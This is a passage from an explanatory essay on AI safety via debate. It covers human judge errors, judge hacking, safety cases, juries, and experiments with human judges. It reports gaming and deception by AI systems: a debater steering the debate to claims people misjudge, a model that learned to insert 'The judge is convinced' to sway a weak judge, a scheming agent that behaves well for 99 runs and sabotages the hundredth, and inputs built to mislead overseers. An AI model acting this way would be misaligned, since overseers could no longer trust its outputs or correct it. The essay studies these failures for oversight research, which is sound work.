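Suppose people would misjudge 1% of the claims on which a debate might end, and a dishonest Bob can steer the debate to any of 500 claims. If the errors are independent, the chance that people would misjudge at least one of the 500 is

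1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

The judge is right about 99% of claims, yet Bob almost always has a claim he could win with because the judge would get it wrong. For the chance that Bob has such a claim to fall to 1%, the judge could get only about one claim in 50,000 wrong. To show such a low error rate with 95% confidence, developers would need the judge to answer about 150,000 random test questions without a mistake.

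The errors may not be independent. If claims that mislead people come in groups of 50 on the same subject, Bob's 500 claims contain only ten groups, and the chance that he has a misleading claim falls to about 10%. But when he does, he has at least 50, which makes one easier to find.

Bob also has to know which claims people get wrong. Doubly-efficient debate already requires debaters to predict human answers, and a debater who does this well can predict human mistakes too. Training reinforces whatever wins, so Bob can learn to exploit these mistakes without intending to deceive. Alice can predict the same mistakes and may be able to avoid them, for example by quoting the code that sets the clock instead of the confusing documentation. She can't avoid them if every argument for her conclusion includes some claim that people misjudge, because Bob can attack that claim.

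Voudouris, Witte and Akata call this problem judge hacking in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win. The judge's performance on the worst claim a debater can reach is therefore what matters. Models already learn to exploit judges in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model learned to insert remarks such as "The judge is convinced" when it argued without an opponent before a weak AI judge.

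### Debate with an oracle that makes mistakes

The proofs for doubly-efficient debate do not cover judge hacking, because they treat the answers of the human-judgment oracle O as correct by definition. This is reasonable for a legal contract, one of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' examples, because a contract's meaning depends on how people would interpret it, but it is less reasonable for the hospital's clock. To settle whether debate can work when O is sometimes wrong, theorists first need a standard of correctness outside O and an assumption about how often O departs from it.

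UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes one such assumption. People are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, but nobody knows which questions those are. The proposal then gives Bob, who is trying to refute Alice's claim, an extra power. He chooses a classifier R that marks some questions as unreliable, and if the debate asks a marked question, he may replace the human answer with any answer he likes. The rule that limits him is

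P(R marks a question drawn from μ) ≤ ε.

If Alice's claim is false, Bob can mark the questions that people get wrong and correct the answers, so Alice gains nothing from human error. If her claim is true, a dishonest Bob can use the same power to replace correct answers with wrong ones. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives an ε fraction of errors.

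Long arguments have trouble meeting this condition. Suppose Alice correctly says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim, and a majority is enough to establish it. Bob has to reverse 17 of those 99 entries, or about 17%, so her argument survives an ε of 1%. If each entry depends in the same way on 99 further entries, Bob needs to reverse only 17 × 17 of the 9,801 answers at the bottom, or about 3%. With a third level, he needs to reverse only about 0.5%, which is less than ε, so Alice loses. If every part of an argument has to hold, a single false answer defeats it.

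R has to cover every possible question, so Bob cannot write it out. UK AISI suggests saving a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, and asking a fresh copy of Cliff about each question. The judge can test Cliff on random questions from μ to check that it does not reject too much, and this check needs no human answers. But Cliff must have a good strategy for the whole debate in advance, which UK AISI acknowledges could be very hard.

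It is also unclear what μ should be. People may be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally receive, but trained debaters could steer nearly every debate into that 1%. Developers could instead measure errors on the questions that trained debaters actually reach, which they can observe. But training pushes debaters towards questions people get wrong, so it becomes harder to justify assuming that errors are few.

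A broad distribution can also let Bob change every answer that matters to a debate while staying within his limit. A reader of the proposal illustrated this with an oracle that knows whether any given computer program eventually stops. If the debate is about one program and μ covers all programs, the questions relevant to that program are a tiny share of the total, so Bob could rewrite all of their answers.

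Developers also have to choose ε. They could compare ordinary answers with those of larger, more expert teams that take more time, but this would miss mistakes that the experts make too. Or they could raise ε until debate stops making progress on useful questions and then lower it a little. This finds the largest ε at which debate still makes progress, which may be smaller than the true rate of human error.

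### Checks with a known chance of error

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for human error in a different way. A single model defends a claim, and a person repeatedly chooses something to check and asks the model for the details. The person accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it if any check fails or the allowed rounds run out first.

The guarantee requires limits, for each round, on how often a correctly performed check would pass a false claim and on how often the person performs a check wrongly. Given these limits, the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level, whatever the model outputs and even if the rounds are not independent. For a true claim, the chance of acceptance is at least the product of the chances that each round goes well, provided enough checks fit within the allowed rounds.

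One of the paper's examples is a conference schedule that must meet many requirements, such as never putting a speaker in two rooms at once. The person picks requirements to check at random. Suppose there are 20, the schedule breaks one of them, and the person overlooks a conflict 10% of the time. The bad schedule passes each check with a probability of at most

1 − 0.9/20 = 95.5%.

A schedule must pass 66 checks to bring the chance of accepting a flawed one below 5%. If the person also wrongly fails 1% of sound entries, a sound schedule passes all 66 checks only about half the time. With a better kind of check that would expose a false claim half the time if done correctly, six checks would be enough, and a true claim would pass all six 94% of the time.

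Dividing a review into smaller checks helps only if each check becomes easy enough to offset the added chances of a mistake. In one example, five small random checks of a matrix multiplication meet both error targets, while doing the whole multiplication with the same effort does not. The paper assumed how much effort each task takes. Its simulations used language models in both roles, so they do not show how reliable people are.

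Random selection prevents the model from choosing which entry the reviewer sees, but it does not help with a conflict that most people would overlook. If reviewers miss the conflict in 90% of attempts, the schedule must pass about 600 checks instead of 66 to give the same protection. If they would miss it every time, no number of checks is enough. A debater can take the judge straight to a flaw that random checks would probably miss, but a dishonest debater can also take the judge to a confusing claim.

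### What the debate safety case asks of people

A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence behind a claim that a system is safe to use in a particular way. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl and colleagues outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company after training by debate. The argument has four steps:

1. Training brings the debaters close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
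2. At such an equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the company uses the agent.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

They do not think current techniques can support a strong argument of this kind. For example, the first step needs evidence that the debaters have not deliberately avoided trying winning strategies to keep training from reinforcing them, and nobody yet knows how to get that evidence reliably.

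Human reliability matters most in the second step. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an impractically large process in which every argument is explored and a judge assesses every leaf claim. Debate may reproduce this process perfectly and still be wrong if the answers at the leaves are wrong. They expect random errors to average out during training, so they ask for limits on how far human answers differ systematically from the truth and how far the simulated judge differs systematically from the people it imitates. These differences can add up, so if people are wrong about 1% of questions and the simulation differs from them on another 1%, it could be wrong about 2%. A scheming simulator might even misrepresent people deliberately, perhaps in collusion with the debaters.

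Developers could test human judges with trial debates in mathematics, where they can check the answers, but success there may not carry over to other subjects. Where they can't check the answers, they can look for known biases but may miss unknown ones. They would also have to decide how much systematic error is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

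The proposed setting limits the damage that mistakes can do. The agent works on conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, none of which involve value judgments. Each question would take a person about 5 to 15 days. The agent runs in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. A separate copy of the system answers developers' questions but cannot run code. The case also assumes that the system is not extremely superhuman.

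Buhl and colleagues consider this a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Let L be the largest loss from one decision and k the number of decisions before retraining. The setting is low-stakes if L × k is small compared with everything at stake. With a perfect training signal, the total loss over T decisions grows no faster than L × k × √T, so taking a hundred times as many decisions increases this bound only tenfold.

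Systematic human error undermines this calculation. Retraining corrects actions that the judge recognises as bad, but reinforces bad actions that the judge wrongly approves. If the judge wrongly approves bad actions in a fixed share of decisions, the possible damage grows in proportion to the number of decisions. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every remaining error does as much harm as possible, and ask how many errors the agent would need to sabotage the research.

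Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 1% of them are bad, and a successful sabotage needs 50 bad actions. The average run has ten bad actions, and if the errors are independent, the chance of 50 in one run is less than one in a billion. But a scheming agent could behave perfectly for 99 runs and make every action in the hundredth bad, and its average error rate would still be 1%. The safety case therefore needs a limit on errors within each run, which a low average error rate does not guarantee. It also needs the runs to be isolated so that the agent cannot spread one sabotage over several runs. Resetting the datacentre is meant to prevent this, though copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

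### When one error is catastrophic

If one bad action is enough to cause a catastrophe, a 1% error rate makes at least one bad action almost certain in a run of 1,000. Keeping that chance below 1% would require an error rate of about one in 100,000. Approving the hospital's software change is close to this case, because a single backdoor could expose every patient record and later retraining would not undo the exposure.

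According to UK AISI, the last two steps of the safety case fail in high-stakes settings because too few errors are tolerable and developers cannot rely on retraining after a mistake to stop the agent from behaving worse in use than in training. A verdict from debate would then need support from other evidence, such as tests of the agent's behaviour or examination of its internal workings. UK AISI also hopes developers could use early systems in low-stakes settings to research how to make later, more dangerous ones safe.

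Another idea is to debate many possible actions before carrying one out. The low-stakes proposal already includes a related safeguard, which is to use a research paper only if it passes several separate debates. If independent mistakes by the judges let a false paper pass each debate 10% of the time, it passes three debates only 0.1% of the time. But if the paper relies on a mistake that 90% of people make, it passes all three 73% of the time.

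UK AISI also suggests that people may make fewer errors when an error would be more severe. This seems plausible when reviewers know what depends on their answer, but the importance of a leaf claim can be hard to see. For example, the question of which unit a clock uses looks trivial, even if the answer determines whether a stolen session gives permanent access to patient records.

### Juries with different blind spots

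Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that a diverse jury could make judge hacking harder. It would help because fewer claims would mislead a majority of jurors. Suppose a jury has one member from each of several groups, and each group misjudges 1% of claims. The table shows Bob's chance of finding a claim that misleads most of the jury when he can reach 500 independent claims.

| Jury | Claims that mislead a majority | Chance that Bob can reach one |
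|---|---|---|
| Any number of people with the same blind spots | 1% | 99.3% |
| Three groups with independent blind spots | 0.03% | 14% |
| Five groups with independent blind spots | 0.001% | 0.5% |
| Five groups, with one claim in 1,000 misleading them all | 0.1% | 40% |

Diversity helps a lot in the second and third rows, but in the last row a small shared weakness raises Bob's chance from 0.5% to 40%. Choosing people from different professions might not vary their blind spots enough, since a nurse, an accountant and a programmer could all misread the same ambiguous sentence. Voudouris, Witte and Akata predict that adding jurors with the same biases will not help.

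They leave open how to use jurors' confidence, how to make juries diverse, whether jurors should discuss the claim, and whether people and AI models should judge together. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda raises some of the same questions and suggests giving more weight to confident answers or to people whose past confidence has matched their accuracy. This works only if confident people are more likely to be right about the claims debaters choose. Discussion lets a juror who notices an error explain it to the others, but it can also spread a juror's mistake. Carro and colleagues have begun testing such juries, but their debaters argued assigned statements and did not search for claims that would mislead every juror.

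Even a unanimous verdict may be weak evidence when the debater is strong. *When Consensus Acquits* points out that standard theory assumes judges form their views independently, so each extra vote for conviction makes guilt more likely. That need not hold if someone can influence the whole panel. If twelve independent reviewers are each right 80% of the time, they are all right only about 7% of the time. An unexpectedly high rate of unanimous verdicts could therefore mean that the claims are very easy or that a debater has found a way to mislead everyone.

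### Abstaining, training and restricting the questions

Human judges could abstain when a claim is unclear. Suppose they would misjudge 1% of claims, but recognise four-fifths of those as unclear and abstain. They still misjudge 0.2% of all claims, so if Bob can reach 500 claims, he has a 63% chance of finding at least one he can use. Abstaining helps least with systematic errors that people make confidently.

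The rules also have to specify who benefits when the judge abstains. If neither debater is rewarded, a debater who is losing can steer the debate toward an unclear claim and get a draw. If abstaining counts against the debater who relies on the claim, an honest debater may lose whenever the truth is hard to show. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block questions that people are likely to get wrong. This uses the debaters' knowledge of human errors, but it needs a limit like the one on Bob's classifier.

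Judges can also practise on debates with known answers and learn how earlier debaters misled people. In its agenda, UK AISI asks whether raters can learn how much time to spend on each choice, since in theory they should spend little on very easy or very hard ones. Training can remove known mistakes, but giving every judge the same training may give them the same blind spots. Debaters can look for the remaining mistakes as long as they keep learning.

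*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* illustrates why it matters to update the judge, though in a toy setting where models play every role. When the judge stayed fixed, stronger agents made consultancy less accurate, while debate's accuracy stayed about the same. When the judge trained on the agents' behaviour, consultancy did about as well as debate. People cannot be retrained nearly as often as a small model, so human judges may fall behind debaters that are still learning.

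Restricting debates to questions that people answer reliably deals more directly with the opponent's choice. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list five weaknesses of human supervision:

- biased judgment that depends on context
- conflicting values
- limited attention
- difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise
- too little expertise to verify an answer

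Developers could avoid some of these errors by letting debates end only on short factual claims that a person can check by looking something up or counting. In the hospital example, a person could check the clock's unit this way, but not how much a week of successful tests shows about behaviour under attack. If all the important evidence were like the test results, debate could not answer the question under this rule.

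Researchers also have to test such a restriction on claims that debaters choose after training under it, because a judge who is reliable on ordinary documentation may be unreliable on the strangest passage Bob can find. Even if human accuracy stays the same, reducing the number of claims Bob can choose from lowers his chance of finding a misjudged one. With a 1% error rate, going from 500 claims to five lowers that chance from 99.3% to 4.9%. With the five-group jury in the last row of the table, it falls from 40% to about 0.5%. However, few realistic questions will leave an opponent only five claims to choose from, and nobody has measured how large a real jury's shared blind spots are.

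## What experiments with human judges have found

The calculations about juries assumed that people misjudge 1% or 10% of claims. Experiments with human judges have found much higher error rates, though mostly for whole debates instead of single claims. In two recent studies of debates between AI models, people who had followed both sides chose the wrong answer 30% of the time in one and 42% in the other. They had done worse before the debates, so debate helped. How much it helped depends on what the judges already knew and on what the researchers compared debate with.

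### Debates about a hidden text

To test debate, researchers need questions whose answers they know but the judge does not. Several early experiments used QuALITY, the reading test on which Guan and Hou later trained their models. Parrish and others (2022) tested one-turn and two-turn debates and found that neither helped people answer the questions.

Results improved when debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. In this setting, according to Carro and colleagues, Michael and others found in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that debate worked better than consultancy. Khan and others found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) that human judges benefited substantially from debates between language models. Making the debaters more persuasive raised accuracy further, which is encouraging because it could equally have made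 false answers easier to defend.

Experiments of this kind often use verified quotations. A debater copies a sentence from the hidden text, and a program marks it as genuine if it appears there word for word, so the judge knows the debater didn't make it up. Suppose Alice claims that a character in the story distrusts his brother, and quotes a line in which he locks his desk before the brother arrives. The program confirms the line, but the judge still has to decide whether it shows distrust. In Ought's experiment with film reviews, genuine quotations misled judges because they lacked context. In a debate, Bob can supply the missing context by quoting the next line, in which the character locks his desk against everyone.

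Kenton and others (2024) point out that this design is limited because the debaters' main advantage over the judge is access to information. A judge who could read the story would need no debate. A person supervising a much stronger AI system might have all the relevant documents and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges often have an opinion before a debate starts. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles, for example that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. Each judge first said whether they thought the claim was true and how sure they were. The judge then either followed a three-round debate between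 two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o or heard from a single copy, the consultant, which argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. The models could cite sources, and the judge could question them.

| Judges | Debate: correct before | Debate: correct after | Consultancy: correct before | Consultancy: correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
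| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate made both mainstream and sceptical judges about seven percentage points more accurate. Consultancy also made sceptical judges more accurate, but it made mainstream judges less accurate. As a result, mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, while the gap for sceptical judges was 4.7 points and could be due to chance.

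Consultancy was most harmful when the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Judges kept the right answer in only 49% of these 140 sessions. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of all consultancy sessions, compared with 9% of debates.

Judges were also overconfident after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and a judge who always reports 50% confidence scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate, so even after debate their confidence was a weak predictor of whether they were right.

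The 68 people made 896 judgments, but judgments by the same person are not independent, so the effective sample is smaller than 896. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each person a single debate or consultancy session. They assigned 507 people to five procedures. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion, with ten specific questions on each. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their subject, for example that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and each made three statements of up to 100 words.

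Ninety-two people answered a question, judged a debate about it, and then answered it again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 people) to 57.6% (53 people), with 19 people correcting a wrong answer and four abandoning a right one. Among the 80 people in the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the final accuracy, 53 out of 92, is low. Random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Judges who started with the false general belief improved from 20% to 44%, which is still worse than guessing. The samples are too small to show whether the debate and consultancy groups differ in final accuracy. The debate group gained much more, but it started ten points lower and had more room to improve.

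In a further test, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the first question before the debate. People may have learned something general about the subject, but the result could also be due to chance.

The questions were simple in structure. The debater on the false side also had to defend the false general belief, so a judge who remembered Concorde could settle most debates about supersonic aircraft. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not ask experts in each field to check them.

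### What debate has to beat

In these studies, the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would be right half the time, close to the 48.8% accuracy in the second study. This baseline shows how people cope with a system that may be misleading them, but it is easy to beat. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for, and an ordinary AI model usually chooses correctly more than half the time. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recommend open consultancy as a baseline. They knew of no published test in which people using an oversight method had done better than open consultancy with a leading model.

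Open consultancy would probably have beaten debate on the questions about science and technology. Models weaker than the debaters answered about 80% of them correctly without any debate, while people who read a debate answered 57.6% correctly. This suggests that the debates gave judges only a small part of what the debaters knew. Trusting a model without checking is still not oversight, because it fails whenever the model misleads.

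A similar problem affects an earlier success. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and others found that people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and suggest that many people answered from their own knowledge when they could and accepted the model's answer when they could not. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and the model is right on 70% of the rest. Together they score

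0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82%,

even if the person never catches a mistake by the model. If the questions get harder and the person knows only 5% of the answers, the score falls to about 72%, almost the same as the model's own.

On a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, the conversations fit this explanation. People sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so this does not prove that people deferred. The pattern did not appear on the questions from QuALITY, each of which was about a particular story, so people could not already know the answers.

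Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people answered hard two-choice questions after chatting with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Half of them also saw an argument for each answer, which amounts to a debate with one turn per side. People were right 69% of the time without the arguments and 73% with them, so the arguments may have helped a little. Neither group beat the model, which was right 75% of the time on its own.

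The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then researched online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received six questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. This resembles a simple form of recursive reward modelling, with one model both giving the answer and helping people check it.

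The guidance did not help. People who received it were right 73% of the time, and the others 74%. Accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have given 75%. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. Many participants found nothing that contradicted the answer and took this as evidence for it. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

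The guidance was partly to blame. Experts looked at the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly and judged that only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. This may explain why the result differs from OpenAI's finding that a model's criticisms helped people find flaws in summaries. The research questions left people to find the mistake themselves in an unfamiliar subject, whereas a good criticism would have identified it, and a debater would have had a reason to point it out.

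### Votes, confidence and discussion

Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups judge better than individuals. Some participants read a debate, answered on their own, and then discussed it with other people or with two AI models that argued for opposite sides. Others only read a debate. After the experiment, the researchers formed 72 groups of three from both sets of participants, putting together people who had read the same debate. They calculated each group's answer from the answers its members gave before any discussion, first by majority vote and then by giving more weight to confident members.

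| Procedure | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Majority of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Confidence-weighted vote of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion with people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Weighted voting had the highest final accuracy, but it was right in only two more groups than simple majority voting (47 versus 45). Voting also makes the effect of debate look larger than it is for individuals. Suppose debate raises individual accuracy from 46% to 60%, and people's mistakes are independent. By the same arithmetic as for the panels of reviewers, the accuracy of a three-person majority vote then rises from 44% to 65%, a gain of 21 points, compared with 14 for each individual.

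These 72 groups are too few to show how many mistakes people share. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of three should be right 65% of the time when mistakes are independent and 60% when everyone makes the same ones. The observed 62.5% fits both, since the margin of error is about 11 points either way.

Talking with each other made people more confident but no more accurate. Groups of two to four talked for 3 to 10 minutes, and their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Confidence rose by the same amount among people who talked with the AI models. They were slightly more accurate, but that could be due to chance. In these short conversations, about as many people abandoned right answers as corrected wrong ones.

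Confidence was more useful for deciding which verdicts to keep. Among people who had read a debate, accuracy was 61% overall and 75% among those who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Keeping only these confident verdicts would discard 72% of the judgments, and a quarter of the rest would still be wrong. This is weak support for letting judges abstain, and a debater who had learned to make people confident could weaken it further.

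### Changing how one side argues

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, set out to exploit particular human biases. The researchers in the experiments above did not, although their debaters did try to persuade the judge. Liu and colleagues used language models to help write debates about four detective stories, which the judges had not read. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and each spoke three times. In 64 of the 68 debates, the researchers changed how one side presented its case, using one of four rhetorical techniques aimed at known biases in human judgment. They altered the true side and the false side equally often.

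Each of the 369 participants judged one debate. On average, the changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. If the two sides would otherwise win equally often, the altered side would win 58.6% of the time. Moving the alteration from one side to the other would therefore change a side's chance of winning by about 17 points.

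The figure covers all four techniques together. The separate estimates ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant, so the experiment does not show which techniques work. It also does not measure the effect of typical rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues selected the altered debates. They first showed each one to six AI judges and kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the altered side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. This selection may be reasonable for a study of training, because a debater that trains against a model of the judge also keeps whatever wins, over far more attempts.

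The experiment never altered both sides of the same debate. In training, both debaters would learn any technique that worked, so its effects might cancel out unless it helped false answers more than true ones. The pooled result does not show whether any technique did this.

People who noticed the technique resisted it better. The 30% who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But people already inclined to reject that side may also have been quicker to call it biased.

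Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. However, the order was fixed within each story, so two of the stories may just have been easier. The two figures average 52%, which suggests that judges did little better than guessing.

Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This fits the theory of debate, because a question such as whose footprints were in the hall is closer to a good leaf claim than a question about motive. But the judges chose what to focus on, so the difference does not show that telling judges to look at physical evidence would make them more accurate.

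### Persuasion without an opponent

AI models can now persuade people better than skilled human persuaders can, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI model that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI models raised it by 4.6 points more. Another eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, did not make the debaters significantly more persuasive.

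The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that the other party had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

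These conversations resemble consultancy more than debate, because there was one persuader and no opponent to reply. The policy questions had no correct answers, so the experiment measured how far people's views moved, not how often they were wrong. In a debate between two AI models, each side could produce 37 claims, and being more persuasive than humans would not favour either side.

The results still show that if a judge decided by general impression, a debater who made 37 claims could gain from all of them, while the opponent would have time to answer only a few. In debate, only the disputed claim is supposed to count, but nobody has tested whether people can ignore the others when a model argues at full length. Limits on length would help, and most debate experiments already use them.

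When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after a median of ten months, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading does little to protect debate, because training uses the verdict the judge gives right after the exchange.

### The missing measurements

Nearly all these experiments measure only whether the judge's final verdict was correct. If a judge picks the wrong side, the result does not show whether the judge misread the last claim, misunderstood how it bore on the question, or never followed the argument that far. Each failure needs a different remedy, such as better evidence, clearer judging instructions or a different format. Ought's experiment separated these steps, but its arguments came from people and had only two levels. Researchers could learn more from existing debates by showing the final disputed claim to new judges who have not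 read the rest.

The debates were also short, with three statements per side. Debaters could name a disagreement and exchange a few replies, but they could not narrow a 40,000-line software change to one line of documentation. In theory, debate should have the largest advantage over direct grading on long problems, so these experiments may underestimate that advantage. The risk may also be greater than they show, since a longer debate gives a dishonest debater more places to hide a mistake.

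Too few people judged each question for researchers to separate random errors from systematic ones. Rahman and colleagues collected fewer than four debate judgments per claim on average, and Liu and colleagues planned for five people per altered debate. If four out of five people get a question wrong, researchers cannot be sure whether most people would get it wrong. A study comparing two oversight methods also needs about 1,250 independent judgments for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 75% accuracy.

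Above all, none of the debaters was both far more capable than people and trained at length to win their verdicts. Khan and others made their debaters more persuasive, and the detective debates were screened on AI judges, but neither process lets a debater learn over thousands of rounds which claims people misjudge. People's average accuracy with today's debaters is therefore weak evidence of how they would do on the worst claim a trained debater could find. To measure that, people would have to judge the claims that trained debaters choose. Showing with 95% confidence that people misjudge at most 1% of those claims would require them to judge about 300 in a row correctly, and researchers would have to repeat the test as the debaters kept learning.

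## Inputs built to mislead the overseer

A judge who misreads the documentation about the hospital's clock is still trying to answer the question, and a clearer page or more time would probably fix the mistake. Some inputs may cause a different kind of failure. A threat could make a judge who knows the right answer give the wrong one. A trick in how the screen presents the evidence, or a bewildering message, could make someone fail on a normally easy question. In his work on amplification, Christiano calls such inputs attacks, which he defines as sequences of messages that make a person stop cooperating with whoever they are answering, for example by being dishonest or ignoring instructions.

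Attacks and ordinary mistakes overlap. Rhetorical techniques shifted some verdicts in the detective debates, but the judges were still weighing the evidence. A successful attack could produce a wrong answer even to an easy question, so splitting a hard question into easier ones gives no protection if the attack still reaches the person answering one of them.

### How a search finds rare inputs

Training may find attacks that are too rare for anyone to meet by chance, because it moves the model towards whatever has won more approval so far. If one message in a billion misleads the judge, a training run that tried ten million messages at random would have only about a 1% chance of finding one.

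Suppose a message has 30 features, each with two possible forms, and only one of the roughly one billion combinations fully misleads the judge. If each correct feature raises the judge's approval slightly, changing one feature at a time finds that combination in about 30 comparisons. If approval stays the same until all 30 are right, the search needs hundreds of millions of attempts. Christiano therefore measures security by how hard bad inputs are to find, not by how common they are.

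Good average performance is little evidence that an overseer can handle inputs built to mislead it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes an attack on KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Researchers trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself, and the opponent won 97% of games. People may have similar weaknesses that are harder to find, because experiments on people are expensive and nobody can inspect a brain as closely as a program. Models that stand in for human judges make such weaknesses easier to find, since a debater can try arguments on a simulated judge millions of times. Some of the weaknesses it finds will exist only in the simulated judge, but that judge's verdicts still shape the debater's training.

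Developers could limit the search, for example by keeping a trained model close to one that imitates people. Christiano thinks this may help, but that developers still have to fix the weaknesses. A system that considers many actions and takes the highest-rated one will often outperform a system that does not, so a safe method has to stay safe under that kind of search.

### Random failures and shared failures

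Reliability amplification combines several copies of an agent so that the group fails less often than one copy does. In Christiano's version, three copies discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

If each of three copies goes wrong at random 1% of the time, two rarely go wrong together, as with the panels of reviewers. Exactly one goes wrong in about 3% of decisions, and the outcome then depends on whether the other two can recognise a good proposal. If they can't and choose effectively at random, the bad proposal wins a third of those cases, and the group is no more reliable than a single copy. The copies also have to be about equally capable, because one very capable bad copy could win the discussion.

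Amplification needs some correction of this kind. If an answer depends on ten copies and each has a 1% chance of ruining it, the answer goes wrong nearly 10% of the time, and further rounds would raise that rate.

Repetition does not help if a single input misleads every copy. If a clever argument persuades one copy of H to sabotage the work, ten copies who read it will probably do the same. Researchers found a similar limit with ensembles of reward models, which reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it because all the models made similar errors. Amplification also passes the misled copy's answer to other copies. According to FAR.AI's essay, one bad answer could "infect" the rest of the question tree.

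Security amplification is meant to deal with these shared failures. It combines copies of an overseer to make inputs that mislead the whole group harder to find than inputs that mislead a single copy. Developers would start with a person and train a model that inherits the person's weaknesses. They would then combine copies of the model into a more secure group, train a new model on the group's answers, and repeat.

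Each round has to multiply the attacker's work. Doubling the work every round makes an attack about a million times harder to find after 20 rounds, while adding the original amount each round makes it only 21 times harder. The method also has to remove weaknesses that nobody has identified, since the attacker may be better at finding them than the developers are. Even if it succeeds, it removes only the weaknesses that came from the person, and training the model can introduce others.

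### Meta-execution

Christiano's proposed method, meta-execution, has a group of copies answer a question without any of them seeing the whole input. It works as follows:

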